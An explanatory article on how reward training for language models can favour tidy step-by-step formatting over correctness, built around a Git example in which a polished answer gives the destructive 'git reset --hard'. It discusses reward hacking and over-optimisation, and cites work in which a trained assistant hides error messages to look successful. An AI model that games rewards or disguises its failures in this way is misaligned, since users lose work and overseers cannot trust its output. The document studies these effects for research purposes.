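# Step-by-step formatting in AI answers and how reward training favours apparent thoroughness

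## What counts as step-by-step formatting, and how preferences become rewards

Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to answer technical questions with headings, numbered steps and blocks of code. Their developers train them partly on judgements about which of two answers is better. The judge sees an answer's layout as well as its content, and a tidy layout can make the answer seem more careful than it is. Researchers have therefore asked how much this training rewards correct content and how much it rewards apparent thoroughness, the impression that an answer is complete and careful, whether or not it is right.

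Take a question about Git, a program with which software developers record successive versions of their files. A user has just made a commit (one recorded version) and wants to undo it but keep the changes. Answer S is a single line:

```
git reset --soft HEAD~1
```

Answer T has a heading, "How to safely undo your last commit", and five numbered steps. The user should open a terminal in the project folder, run `git status` to see the state of the files, run `git log` to confirm which commit came last, enter the command below, and run `git status` again to check the result. The command stands in a code block of its own:

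```
git reset --hard HEAD~1
```

Answer S does what the user asked, while Answer T wipes out changes the user wanted to keep. `HEAD` is Git's name for the current commit and `HEAD~1` is its name for the one before, so both commands move the branch back by one commit. They differ only in what happens to the files. According to the Git manual (2026), `--soft` leaves the files and the staged changes (those marked for the next commit) as they were, while `--hard` overwrites the files with the version from the older commit.

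Step 5 of answer T makes matters worse because `git status` normally reports that there is nothing to commit after a hard reset, which a beginner could easily read as success. Answer T doesn't warn about this, or explain that the user can recover the old commit through `ORIG_HEAD`, a pointer Git keeps to it, but can't recover edits made after that commit and never committed.

### What steps are for

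The steps in answer T are of little use to anyone, but steps in other answers can be useful. Some of them help the model. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If a model first writes that the user wants to keep the changes and that the files must therefore stay as they are, it becomes more likely to write `--soft` next. Steps of this kind are called "working", which is text that a model writes before its answer and that can help it reach the right one.

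Many current models do their working separately from the answer. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe from Amazon for training an openly available model whose chat format has a separate block for reasoning. In long conversations used as training examples, the recipe removes the reasoning from earlier exchanges and keeps only the replies. A model without such a block has to do its working inside the answer, where the reader may take it for explanation.

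Other steps are instructions that the reader must carry out in order. Git's manual, for example, explains how to redo a faulty commit. The user runs `git reset --soft HEAD^`, where `HEAD^` means the previous commit, corrects the files, and then runs `git commit -a -c ORIG_HEAD`, which makes a new commit and starts from the old one's message. The reader needs the numbers beside these steps because running the last command before the reset would undo the new commit and leave the faulty one in place.

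Other steps only present the answer. Examples include a heading above a one-line reply, a numbered list of considerations that have no order, and an instruction to open a terminal when the reader is clearly already using one. Such presentation can be pleasant to read, but it doesn't make the model more likely to be right or help the reader act.

One text can serve all of these functions at once. Suppose the user also wants to remove a password from the undone commit and then commit again. In step 1, a model might write that the files have to survive the reset, so `--soft` is the right option. It might then tell the user to delete the password in step 2 and commit in step 3. Step 1 helped the model choose the command, the order matters to the user, and the numerals make the whole reply look careful, but nothing in the formatting distinguishes these functions.

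If raters prefer answers with steps, they may be responding to better answers that the working produced, to instructions that are easier to follow, or to looks alone. Only the last of these is a fault in the rating. The obvious experiments don't separate these causes well. Removing the numbering from a finished answer keeps the benefit of the working, because the model has already reached its conclusion, but may remove an order that the reader needed. Asking the model for plain prose from the start may remove the working too, and the answers could then get worse for reasons unrelated to appearance.

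Steps and headings also make answers longer, so formatting is hard to separate from length. Manning's *Style and information*, a textbook chapter on how training changes the way models write, uses one word, "chattiness", for growing length, heavy use of markdown (the typing conventions that produce headings and bold text) and bulleted lists. It also treats style as closely tied to the information itself. That is fair for the Git procedure, since putting its lines out of order would change the information and make it worse.

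Formatting is the visible structure of an answer: its numbered steps, lists, headings, bold text and code blocks. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) studies a broader set of seven patterns in preference data: length, emojis, exclamation marks, links, an affirmative tone, bold text and lists. Tone and length are worth keeping separate from formatting, because a long answer can be one unbroken paragraph and a short one can consist of bullets. Code blocks are an awkward case because they mark exactly what the user should copy, which is useful even in an answer as short as S.

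### From demonstrations to a reward

A model first learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, stresses that this base model does not yet answer questions. Given the Git question, it might well follow it with another question, as a forum page would. Several further stages turn it into an assistant.

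*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training sequence that most later methods adapt. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, started from GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, called demonstrations, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them on a set of about 13,000 prompts. This stage is known as supervised fine-tuning.

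Models trained by imitation copy layout as much as content. *WildTrace* (2026) lists "the desired format and style" among the things supervised fine-tuning is meant to teach. Chang and colleagues want consistent formats from it so that the programs that later check the model's answers can parse them. Their mixture has about nine million examples from public datasets, and other language models wrote the responses in several of those datasets. A model can therefore pick up the habit of numbering steps from another model before anyone has compared two answers.

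In the next stage, comparison, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking gives a set of preference pairs, which are two answers to one prompt with a label for the better one. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives thirty-six. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. Two labelers agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, so a single label is a fairly noisy record of what people in general would choose.

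Comparisons are useful because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a proxy for such a formula. People can also judge answers that they could not have written. However, a label records only which answer the rater chose, not why. A rater who does not know what `--hard` does may pick answer T, and the resulting pair is identical to one from a rater who checked what it does and also picked T.

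The researchers then use the pairs to train a reward model. This is itself a language model, altered so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out one number, the reward r. The link between rewards and choices is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive difference gives a probability close to 1.

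Suppose a reward model gives answer S a reward of 1 and answer T a reward of 2. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose T about 73% of the time. Rewards of 101 and 102 would give the same prediction because only the difference matters, so a reward on its own has no meaning as a grade.

Training works in the other direction, from raters' choices to rewards. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose T and 1.31 if the rater chose S. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the average penalty as small as possible. If 73 raters in 100 prefer T, the average is lowest when T's reward exceeds S's by about 1. The reward model is then working correctly when it gives the wrong answer, T, the higher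 reward, because it is trained to predict raters' choices.

Everything that sways a rater ends up in a single number, the reward. In *Lecture 8* of his course on this kind of training, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things compressed into it. The formula doesn't specify when the reward comes to favour form over correctness, which is a matter for theory and experiment.

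The last stage trains the policy, the model that will talk to users. Ouyang and colleagues started with the model trained on demonstrations and gave it about 31,000 more prompts, with no human labels. For each prompt, the policy wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm changed the policy to raise the scores. They subtracted a penalty from the score when the policy's token choices drifted from those of the starting model, to guard against answers that score higher without being better. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the new policy's answers.

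### Ways of using a preference or a check

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest use of a reward model. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change, but if S and T were the two candidates and T had the higher reward, the user would receive T.

Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) in their last stage. PPO changes the policy in small steps, making answers more likely when they score higher than a second network, the critic, predicted, and less likely when they score lower. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used successor according to *WildTrace*, has no critic and instead compares several answers to the same prompt with one another.

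Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Basic DPO generates no new answers during training, which saves work that PPO requires (*Large Language Models*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues also use an iterative version, in which the current policy generates new answers, a reward model labels them, and the policy trains on those pairs.

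An AI judge is a language model prompted to compare answers or grade one. It can replace human labelers, as OpenAI's GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, one of the datasets Zhang and colleagues examine. It can also supply rewards during training. In one training set-up in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), the smaller model GPT-4o-mini judges whether each answer satisfies a checklist.

A checked reward comes from a program that tests the outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the reference or code passes its tests. For the Git question, a program could run each answer's command in a scratch project, then look for the user's changes. S would pass and T would fail. The heading and the numbers wouldn't affect the result as long as the program could find the command.

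Preference pairs can also come from automated checks instead of human opinion. Lambert describes pairs in which a program labels a correct solution to a mathematical problem as better than an incorrect one. The label is then based on correctness, but the policy still learns from both whole answers, including their layout.

Training recipes use these signals in different orders. *Olmo 3* (2025) trains an open model with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checked rewards. Chang and colleagues use checked rewards in mathematics and coding early and leave the preference reward until the end. They reason that a policy has the most room to game a reward when a judge is assessing open-ended answers, so putting that stage last limits how long the policy is exposed to it.

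Lambert's rule of thumb is that developers use preferences when a question has no right answer to check, such as which explanation is clearer. Technical answers can be checked in some respects but not others. A program can test whether a command keeps the user's changes, but a person, or a model standing in for one, has to judge whether this user needed one line or five steps.

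## Why a learned reward can pay for form: the theoretical argument

Formatting raises the reward whenever it sways raters' choices. The argument that it raises the reward more than it should depends on three conditions: formatting correlates with quality in the answers raters have seen, raters need time or knowledge to detect errors, and a model can produce formatting as easily when it is wrong as when it is right.

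### What each condition contributes

People who know a procedure well can write it out in order, so a rater in a hurry can reasonably take numbered steps as a sign that the writer knew the subject. If formatted answers were no better than plain ones, a rater who cared only about correctness would have no reason to favour them. Some raters might still prefer how they look, so the argument would be weaker without this link to quality, but it wouldn't fail.

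This no longer holds if errors are easy to see. Raters who knew that `--hard` wipes out the user's changes would reject answer T however neat it was. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the opposite case, where a rater sees only part of what a system did and guesses the rest. Training on such a rater's choices favours whatever looks best to the rater. They prove that if the resulting policy falls short of the best one, it makes its work look better than it is, does the task less well in order to make a good impression, or both. In their example, an assistant installs software and sends the error messages where the user won't see them. A rater who doesn't know what `--hard` does is in much the same position, even though they can read every line of answer T, and the clean `git status` at the end is as reassuring as the absence of an error message.

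In the same analysis, the problem disappears if the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the policy behaves. Such a rater would know how often the policy's five-step answers are wrong and would discount the steps accordingly. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

It matters that form is easy to produce, because a signal that takes effort can stay reliable. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied written applications for coding jobs on the website Freelancer.com. Before language models were common, tailoring an application to the job took effort, and it took capable workers less. An application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as a bid $26 lower, and tailoring predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Once language models could write such applications in seconds, tailoring stopped predicting success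 and employers gave it much less weight. Five tidy steps would likewise remain good evidence that a model understood Git if only a model that did could write them. Employers could change their minds about tailored applications, but a reward model keeps scoring answers the same way until someone retrains it.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, combine these conditions using a result that the economists Holmström and Milgrom published in 1991: agents shift effort towards the tasks that their employer can measure. Suppose a developer gives some quality of an answer a weight w, and the evaluation gives it a weight r. In Wang and Huang's model, the weight that drives the system's behaviour is

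λr + (1 − λ)w

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation governs behaviour. A quality that the evaluation misses altogether keeps only (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang note that formatting is cheap and factual accuracy expensive, and they call the resulting distortion inevitable. That seems too strong for formatting. Qualities in their model compete for a fixed budget of effort, but headings cost so little that a model can usually add them to a correct answer without making it any less correct.

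### A rater who sometimes checks

A small model with invented numbers shows how much checking it takes to protect the right answer. A rater compares S, the correct one-line answer, with T, the wrong answer in five steps. With probability q = 0.3 the rater checks the commands and picks S. Otherwise the rater goes by appearance and picks the formatted answer with probability f = 0.8. Answer T wins only if the rater doesn't check and then prefers the formatting:

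P(T wins) = (1 − q)f = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

A reward model that fits these choices under the Bradley-Terry formula gives T a reward higher than S's by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24.

T wins a majority whenever (1 − q)f is greater than 1/2. Dividing by f and rearranging gives the threshold:

q < 1 − 1/(2f)

With f = 0.8 the threshold is 0.375, so T still wins most comparisons if raters check three in ten, but not if they check four in ten. If unchecked comparisons always went to the formatted answer, raters would have to check half the time. If f were 0.6, checking one comparison in six would be enough. At f = 0.5, where appearance has no influence, T wins only 35% of comparisons at the original checking rate and can't win a majority however rarely raters check.

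Real raters also make mistakes when they check, and some errors are far easier to spot than others. This difference matters because rewards do not follow a simple count of wins. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the general rule. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but the mathematics applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. If the Bradley-Terry formula can match the raters' choices exactly, answers with the trait get a higher average reward when the average log-odds of their beating answers without it is above zero. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)).

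Suppose there are ten wrong but well-formatted answers to the Git question. Nine of them beat S 56% of the time, while the tenth contains an obvious blunder and wins only 1% of the time. Together they win 50.5% of their comparisons with S, but their log-odds average about −0.24, so their average reward is lower than S's. A few errors that nearly everyone catches can cancel a mild preference for formatting across many other answers. The nine answers with subtler errors each still score above S, and training can favour them.

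### How training enlarges a small preference

A reward gap of 0.24 reflects a preference of only 56 to 44, but training doesn't have to preserve that ratio. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. With only two possible answers, let p be the new probability of T and p₀ its starting probability. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to p to zero gives

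p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp((r(T) − r(S))/β)

With more answers the rule has the same form, and each answer's best probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β).

If the starting model is equally likely to write S or T, a reward gap of 0.24 at β = 0.1 changes the odds to exp(2.4), or about 11 to 1 in favour of T. The policy would then give the wrong answer about 92% of the time. At β = 1 it would do so 56% of the time, matching the raters, and any smaller β exaggerates their majority. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.1 for DPO and started it at 0.01 for PPO. At 0.01 the formula gives odds of roughly thirty billion to one, which no real training run would reach. These figures assume that training runs to completion, that the model is flexible enough, and that developers haven't rescaled the rewards.

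A low starting probability limits the effect of the reward. If the starting model writes T once in a thousand answers, the trained model would still write it only about 1% of the time at β = 0.1. But even a rare answer can come to dominate if its reward is high enough. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The rarest, with a starting probability of 2%, is the least acceptable but has the highest reward, because 40% of the reward comes from a spurious score. Reward and acceptability still rise together in the starting model's output, so a developer who examined only typical outputs would find nothing wrong. Strong optimisation would still move probability to the rare, bad output.

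Best-of-n sampling amplifies preferences too. If 20% of a model's answers have a certain style, at least one of 16 samples has it with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. If the reward model always ranks that style first, users will see it 97% of the time instead of 20%. The size of the reward gap makes no difference, since only the ranking counts. Shapira and colleagues show that, when no scores tie, best-of-n sampling multiplies an answer's probability by nUⁿ⁻¹, where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. With 16 samples, the top-scoring answers become 16 times as likely and an answer of median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

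Shapira and colleagues also tested whether reward gaps predict the direction of change. They took questions that contained a user's mistake, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. This supports the mechanism, though the study tested agreement rather than formatting.

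The Git calculation leaves out a better answer, U, which has a heading, five steps and the correct `--soft` command. The 30% of raters who check would choose U over T, and the other 70% would split evenly because both answers have the same formatting, so U would win 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65% of the time. That is a reward gap of 0.62, which at β = 0.1 favours U by nearly 500 to 1. A policy that can write U should therefore learn to write it. The three conditions alone predict that formatting will spread. Correctness would fall as well only under a further condition, such as the model rarely getting the question right or the steps displacing content that the answer needed.

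### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Over-optimisation occurs when pushing a reward higher makes the thing it stands for worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked how the gold score changed.

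The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b as constants fitted to the data, the gold score followed

- d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the decline. A KL penalty, like stopping training early, made the policy move less but did not improve its gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this last finding could depend on their training settings.

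They describe several ways a proxy can fail, and use answer length for two of their examples. Longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Or length and quality may share a cause, such as how much the writer knew, in which case making answers longer won't make them better. Numbered steps fit the second example well, since a model can copy an expert's layout without the expert's knowledge.

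Random error in the proxy is less harmful. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimising the proxy still raises the gold reward, though by less than it raises the proxy. A capped formatting bonus that is unrelated to quality should behave similarly, because once a policy reaches the cap, it can raise its reward further only by improving something else. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimisation remains useful if very good answers are more common than very large scoring errors, but becomes useless and then harmful as large errors become relatively more common.

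The same comparison of extremes can be made for right and wrong answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats their rewards as two bell curves. If correct answers have the higher average reward but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first improves with n and then deteriorates. The approximate turnover point is

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

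where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the rewards for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, the turnover comes at around 260 samples, and a difference of 0.5 in the standard deviations brings it down to about 7. Formatting could plausibly create this pattern, if some wrong answers are visibly broken and others are as polished as answer T.

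*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

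More preference data lets developers optimise further, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Comparisons give information only about the answers they include, and the best of M random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as M grows. If data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain means quadrupling log M, which is the difference between a thousand comparisons and a trillion. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

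None of this would help the Git user. Gao and colleagues measure the gap between a reward model and its labels, and acknowledge that their set-up leaves out labellers who choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Aouad and colleagues allow for noisy labels, but their noise doesn't favour any style. In the Git example, the reward model predicts raters perfectly and the raters are wrong, so more comparisons from the same raters would only confirm that T wins 56% of the time. Extra data helps when a reward model has overgeneralised from formatting that raters had good reason to like, but developers need better checking when raters miss errors.

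### How much reward structure deserves

Some of the reward for structure is justified, since numbered steps and code blocks can make instructions easier to follow. Structure also makes errors easier to find. The command in Answer T is on its own line, where a rater can notice the unfamiliar option and look it up. The same rater might have skimmed past it in a dense paragraph.

In the invented example, suppose the layout of answer T leads raters to check 45% of the time instead of 30%. Even if unchecked comparisons still favour formatting by 80 to 20, T wins only 0.55 × 0.8, or 44% of the time. The reward gap reverses to 0.24 in favour of S, and at β = 0.1 the trained policy prefers the correct answer by 11 to 1. A developer who removed all formatting to prevent bias could reduce checking again and make the labels worse.

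The same layout can either encourage or discourage checking. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports both effects for model-written explanations, which improved people's accuracy overall but reduced it when the explanations were wrong. Whether a learned reward should favour structure therefore depends on which effect is larger for a given kind of question and reader.

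An experiment could separate the effects of correctness and formatting by using four versions of one answer: right and plain, right and formatted, wrong and plain, and wrong and formatted. Raters would score each version on its own, and other people would try to follow it. For the Git question, the experimenters could count how many users still had their changes at the end and how many noticed the wrong option before running the command.

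| Effect of adding formatting | If structure helps readers | If structure only impresses them |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the right answer | Rises | Rises |
| Score of the wrong answer | Falls, as more raters see the error | Rises |
| Users who succeed with the right answer | More | No change |
| Users who notice the error in the wrong answer | More | No change, or fewer |

Both explanations are compatible with a higher score for the right answer, so the score for the wrong answer is more informative. The results will probably be mixed, because formatting might both help people carry out a correct procedure and make them trust a bad one more. The reward for formatting would then be partly deserved.

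A more modest test needs only the scores. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) applies such a test to length. Making an answer wordier without changing its correctness should not lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Applied to formatting, the same standard would let a reward model prefer U to S, since both are correct, but not T to S. It would also detect the opposite mistake of penalising correct answers for being long, which Fein and colleagues found in several recent reward models.

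## What programming sites and preference datasets record

Votes on programming sites and labels in preference datasets record people's choices between technical answers. Most of these people were looking for a good answer or doing a labelling job, so their choices show how ordinary answers fare. The drawback is that ordinary answers differ in many ways at once.

The main programming site is Stack Overflow, where anyone can post or answer questions. Readers vote answers up or down, the site shows each answer's score, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. The site has more than 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts* (Figl, Kirchner and colleagues, 2025).

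### Explanations and comments

In *What makes a good code example?*, an early study of what voters like, Nasehi, Sillito and colleagues (2012) looked at well-received answers on the site. According to Figl and colleagues' summary, they found the explanation around a piece of code to be as important as the code. The average answer in their data had a score of only 1.8, so a handful of votes can separate a well-received answer from an ordinary one. Bafatakis and colleagues (2019), also cited by Figl and colleagues, found that the site's users prefer Python code that breaks fewer rules of the language's style guide.

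Programmers who explain their code and keep it tidy may also write better code, so votes alone don't show whether voters are rewarding the presentation or the code. To separate the two, Figl and colleagues ran an experiment on an imitation of Stack Overflow with three questions about Python: how to make a guessing game, how to find the fourth most common word in an excerpt from *Romeo and Juliet*, and how to handle errors. Each question had three answers, made up of a short explanation and a piece of code. All three answers to a question had code that ran and gave the same or very similar results.

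The researchers varied the comments, which are notes in the code that the computer ignores. One answer to each question had no comments, one had inline comments at the ends of lines, and one had block comments on separate lines above the code they describe. They randomized which code got which kind of comment and the order in which the answers appeared. The 91 participants, many of them students, rated every answer from 1 (not helpful at all) to 7 (very helpful).

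| Average rating | No comments | Inline comments | Block comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices (30 people) | 4.07 | 4.70 | 5.60 |
| Experts (61 people) | 4.39 | 5.10 | 5.48 |

Block comments raised the rating by about 1.5 points among novices and 1.1 among experts, though "expert" only meant at least two years of programming. The groups differed more clearly in how much higher they rated block comments than inline ones, by 0.9 points among novices and less than 0.4 among experts.

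The block comments were close to numbered steps. In the excerpt that Figl and colleagues print, the first begins "First, you need to import", the next group begins with "Now", and a later one marks the start of the loop. The block comments also explain every instruction in the excerpt, while the inline comments explain only two. Readers may therefore have liked the block comments more for how much they explained than for where they were placed. An earlier survey of 102 people by Huang and colleagues (2023) found no considerable difference between block and inline comments.

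The code worked equally well in all three versions, so correctness can't explain the higher ratings. They could still be deserved, because an answer is more useful to people when they understand it. But the experiment measured only how helpful the answers seemed. Nobody had to explain or change the code afterwards, so a comment that only looked thorough could have added the same extra point as one that taught the reader something.

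### Why programmers want steps and code they can run

There are good reasons to expect real benefits. As in the Git manual's procedure, steps can fix an order that matters, and code gives the exact spelling of each option. If the code is complete enough to run, the reader can also try it and see what happens, which is a check that most kinds of advice don't allow. (For the Git user, unfortunately, trying answer T is what destroys the work.)

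Figl and colleagues describe two main ways programmers make sense of code, and comments can help with both. Readers who know roughly what to expect work from the top down, guessing what a program does and then looking for signs that confirm the guess. Readers facing unfamiliar code tend to work from the bottom up, piecing its purpose together from individual lines. Inline comments suit the bottom-up approach, and block comments can also give the overview needed for the top-down one. Misra and colleagues (2020) concluded from experiments with Python that a higher share of relevant comments can shorten the average time people take to solve a problem.

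The top-down route has a weakness that matters for ratings. Brooks, who proposed the theory in 1983, called the confirming signs "beacons" and counted comments among them. A reader who finds the expected beacon takes the guess as confirmed, while a reader who doesn't find one has to examine the code more closely. Suppose answer T put a comment above its command:

```
# Undo the last commit and keep your changes
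git reset --hard HEAD~1
```

The comment is false, but it is what the user hopes to read. On Brooks's account, the user would stop searching there, whereas a command without a comment might have prompted a closer look. This is an inference from his theory, and Figl and colleagues did not test false comments.

False comments aren't rare, however. Jabrayilzade and colleagues (2021) sorted 899 inline comments from three open-source Java projects by type of fault. The most common faults were misdescribing the code and restating the obvious. Both kinds of comment make code look better documented, even though the first can mislead readers and the second adds length without information.

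Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) found that novice software engineers looking for the relevant parts of a Stack Overflow post attended to only 27% of the code and 15 to 21% of the text. Some of this skimming is sensible, since much of a post may be irrelevant to a given reader. But a rater who skims like this can easily miss one wrong option in a command.

### What a vote can miss

Voting on a Stack Overflow answer takes one click, and voters don't have to run the code first. They can also see how earlier readers judged the answer. Gantayat and colleagues (2015) found that once the asker had accepted an answer, other users voted for it over alternatives that had previously scored as well or better. Later votes are therefore not independent checks on the earlier ones, and the total may greatly overstate how many separate judgements were made.

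The gap between votes and correctness is clearest in security, because insecure code usually works. A program that stores passwords badly still lets people log in, so a voter who tries it will see nothing wrong. According to Figl and colleagues, Meng and colleagues (2018) found that scores, acceptance marks and the answerer's reputation could all mislead users into taking insecure advice. In a large experiment by Van der Linden and colleagues (2020), such details affected which code developers chose, regardless of whether it was secure. Developers often relied on the score or the acceptance mark without considering security.

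These findings show that a score can lend credibility to insecure code. They don't show that high-scoring answers are usually insecure, or that voters as a group prefer wrong answers to right ones. Abdalkareem and colleagues (2017) found that programs had a higher percentage of bugs after their developers reused code from the site, but that doesn't establish either claim. Developers who copy code may be short of time or working on something unfamiliar, and either could cause bugs even if the answer is good.

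Figl and colleagues found no effect of scores. Participants who saw scores of 10, 3 and 0 beside the answers gave much the same ratings as participants who saw none. The order of the answers made no difference either. This is probably because participants were told to read every answer and had only three short ones to read, so they could judge the content for themselves. When asked about the real site, participants rated the acceptance mark as the most important thing to look at, giving it 67 out of 100, but its lead over explanations, comments and scores was too small to be statistically reliable.

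This is fairly encouraging for reward models trained on paid labels, since a paid labeller who has two answers and time to read them is in roughly the same position as the participants. It is discouraging for those trained on votes, because a voter on a busy site is often in the position that van der Linden and colleagues studied.

### How votes become training pairs

Figl and colleagues note that Stack Overflow posts have been a major source of training text for language models. A base model can therefore learn from them to follow a paragraph of explanation with a block of code.

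Votes can also enter the later stages of training, because two answers to one question with different vote counts make a ready-made preference pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) mentions two early datasets from online communities. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) covers online forums, and Stack Exchange Preference, named after the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow, covers software engineering.

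Developers have to decide how large a difference in votes is worth counting. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyse Reddit comments from a later version of SHP. Following advice from the dataset's creators, they keep a pair only if the preferred comment has at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. If three comments on a question have 10, 3 and 0 upvotes, the first forms a valid pair with each of the others, but the second and third don't form a pair because neither has 10 upvotes.

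Such a rule removes pairs whose difference is probably due to chance. It can't remove an error that the voters share, and a stricter threshold would only favour answers that had impressed more people. The pair also omits information that a careful reader of the site would have seen, such as a reply warning that a command deletes files.

### What labellers have instructions to reward

Developers who build datasets for training can tell raters what to look for. HelpSteer3-Preference, which Wang and colleagues made at NVIDIA, has 40,476 comparisons, including 8,857 about code. Two different language models, from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. At least three people compared each pair of answers on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction, and justified their choice in a sentence or two.

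Wang and colleagues required labellers for the code questions to have worked in software engineering, and those for science and mathematics to have a relevant degree. They encouraged labellers to check claims on the internet but did not let them use language models. These conditions should raise the share of comparisons in which a labeller notices a mistake.

The instructions also asked labellers to consider whether code had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed established coding styles. Labellers who preferred commented code may therefore have been following these instructions. Figl and colleagues found the same preference without any such instruction, and noted that Stack Overflow's own advice on writing answers didn't mention code comments as of July 2025. A model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference could therefore learn to comment its code from both programmers' taste and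 the developers' wishes, which the labels don't separate.

Asking for comments is reasonable, since code that people can't read is hard to maintain. But a labeller can see at a glance whether comments are present, while checking that they are accurate means working through the code. If two answers have the same number of comments but only one set is accurate, an instruction to look for "sufficient" comments doesn't distinguish between them. Whether the accurate one is rated higher then depends on how carefully the labeller checks correctness.

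Labellers in this dataset agreed closely with each other. Weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.897 for code, where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is high partly because they kept only the three most similar judgements on each pair and discarded pairs where even those were far apart. High agreement also doesn't show that the judgements are accurate, because labellers who share an instruction to reward comments can agree about an answer whose code is wrong.

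Answers to the code questions were the longest in the dataset, averaging 2,101 characters against 1,734 for general questions, because they usually combined code with an explanation. Shell commands like those in the Git example would be rare among them, since Bash, a common language for such commands, accounts for 1% of the code comparisons, or roughly 90 pairs. A reward model trained on this data would have to score the Git answers largely by what it had learned from Python and web pages, where a longer explanation may be more useful.

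Preference datasets can also link layout to the preferred answer by accident. Wang and colleagues describe a flaw in RewardBench, a popular test of reward models. In its mathematics questions, the preferred solutions put their final answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command, while the rejected ones put theirs under the heading "Answer". A reward model could pick the right solution by looking for the box, without following the mathematics. A model that learned from such pairs would acquire a bias against headings.

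### Finding out what a dataset rewards

Most studies of formatting count features chosen in advance, such as bold text or bullet points, so they miss any that the researchers didn't think of. Movva and colleagues instead use a three-stage method that identifies features from the data.

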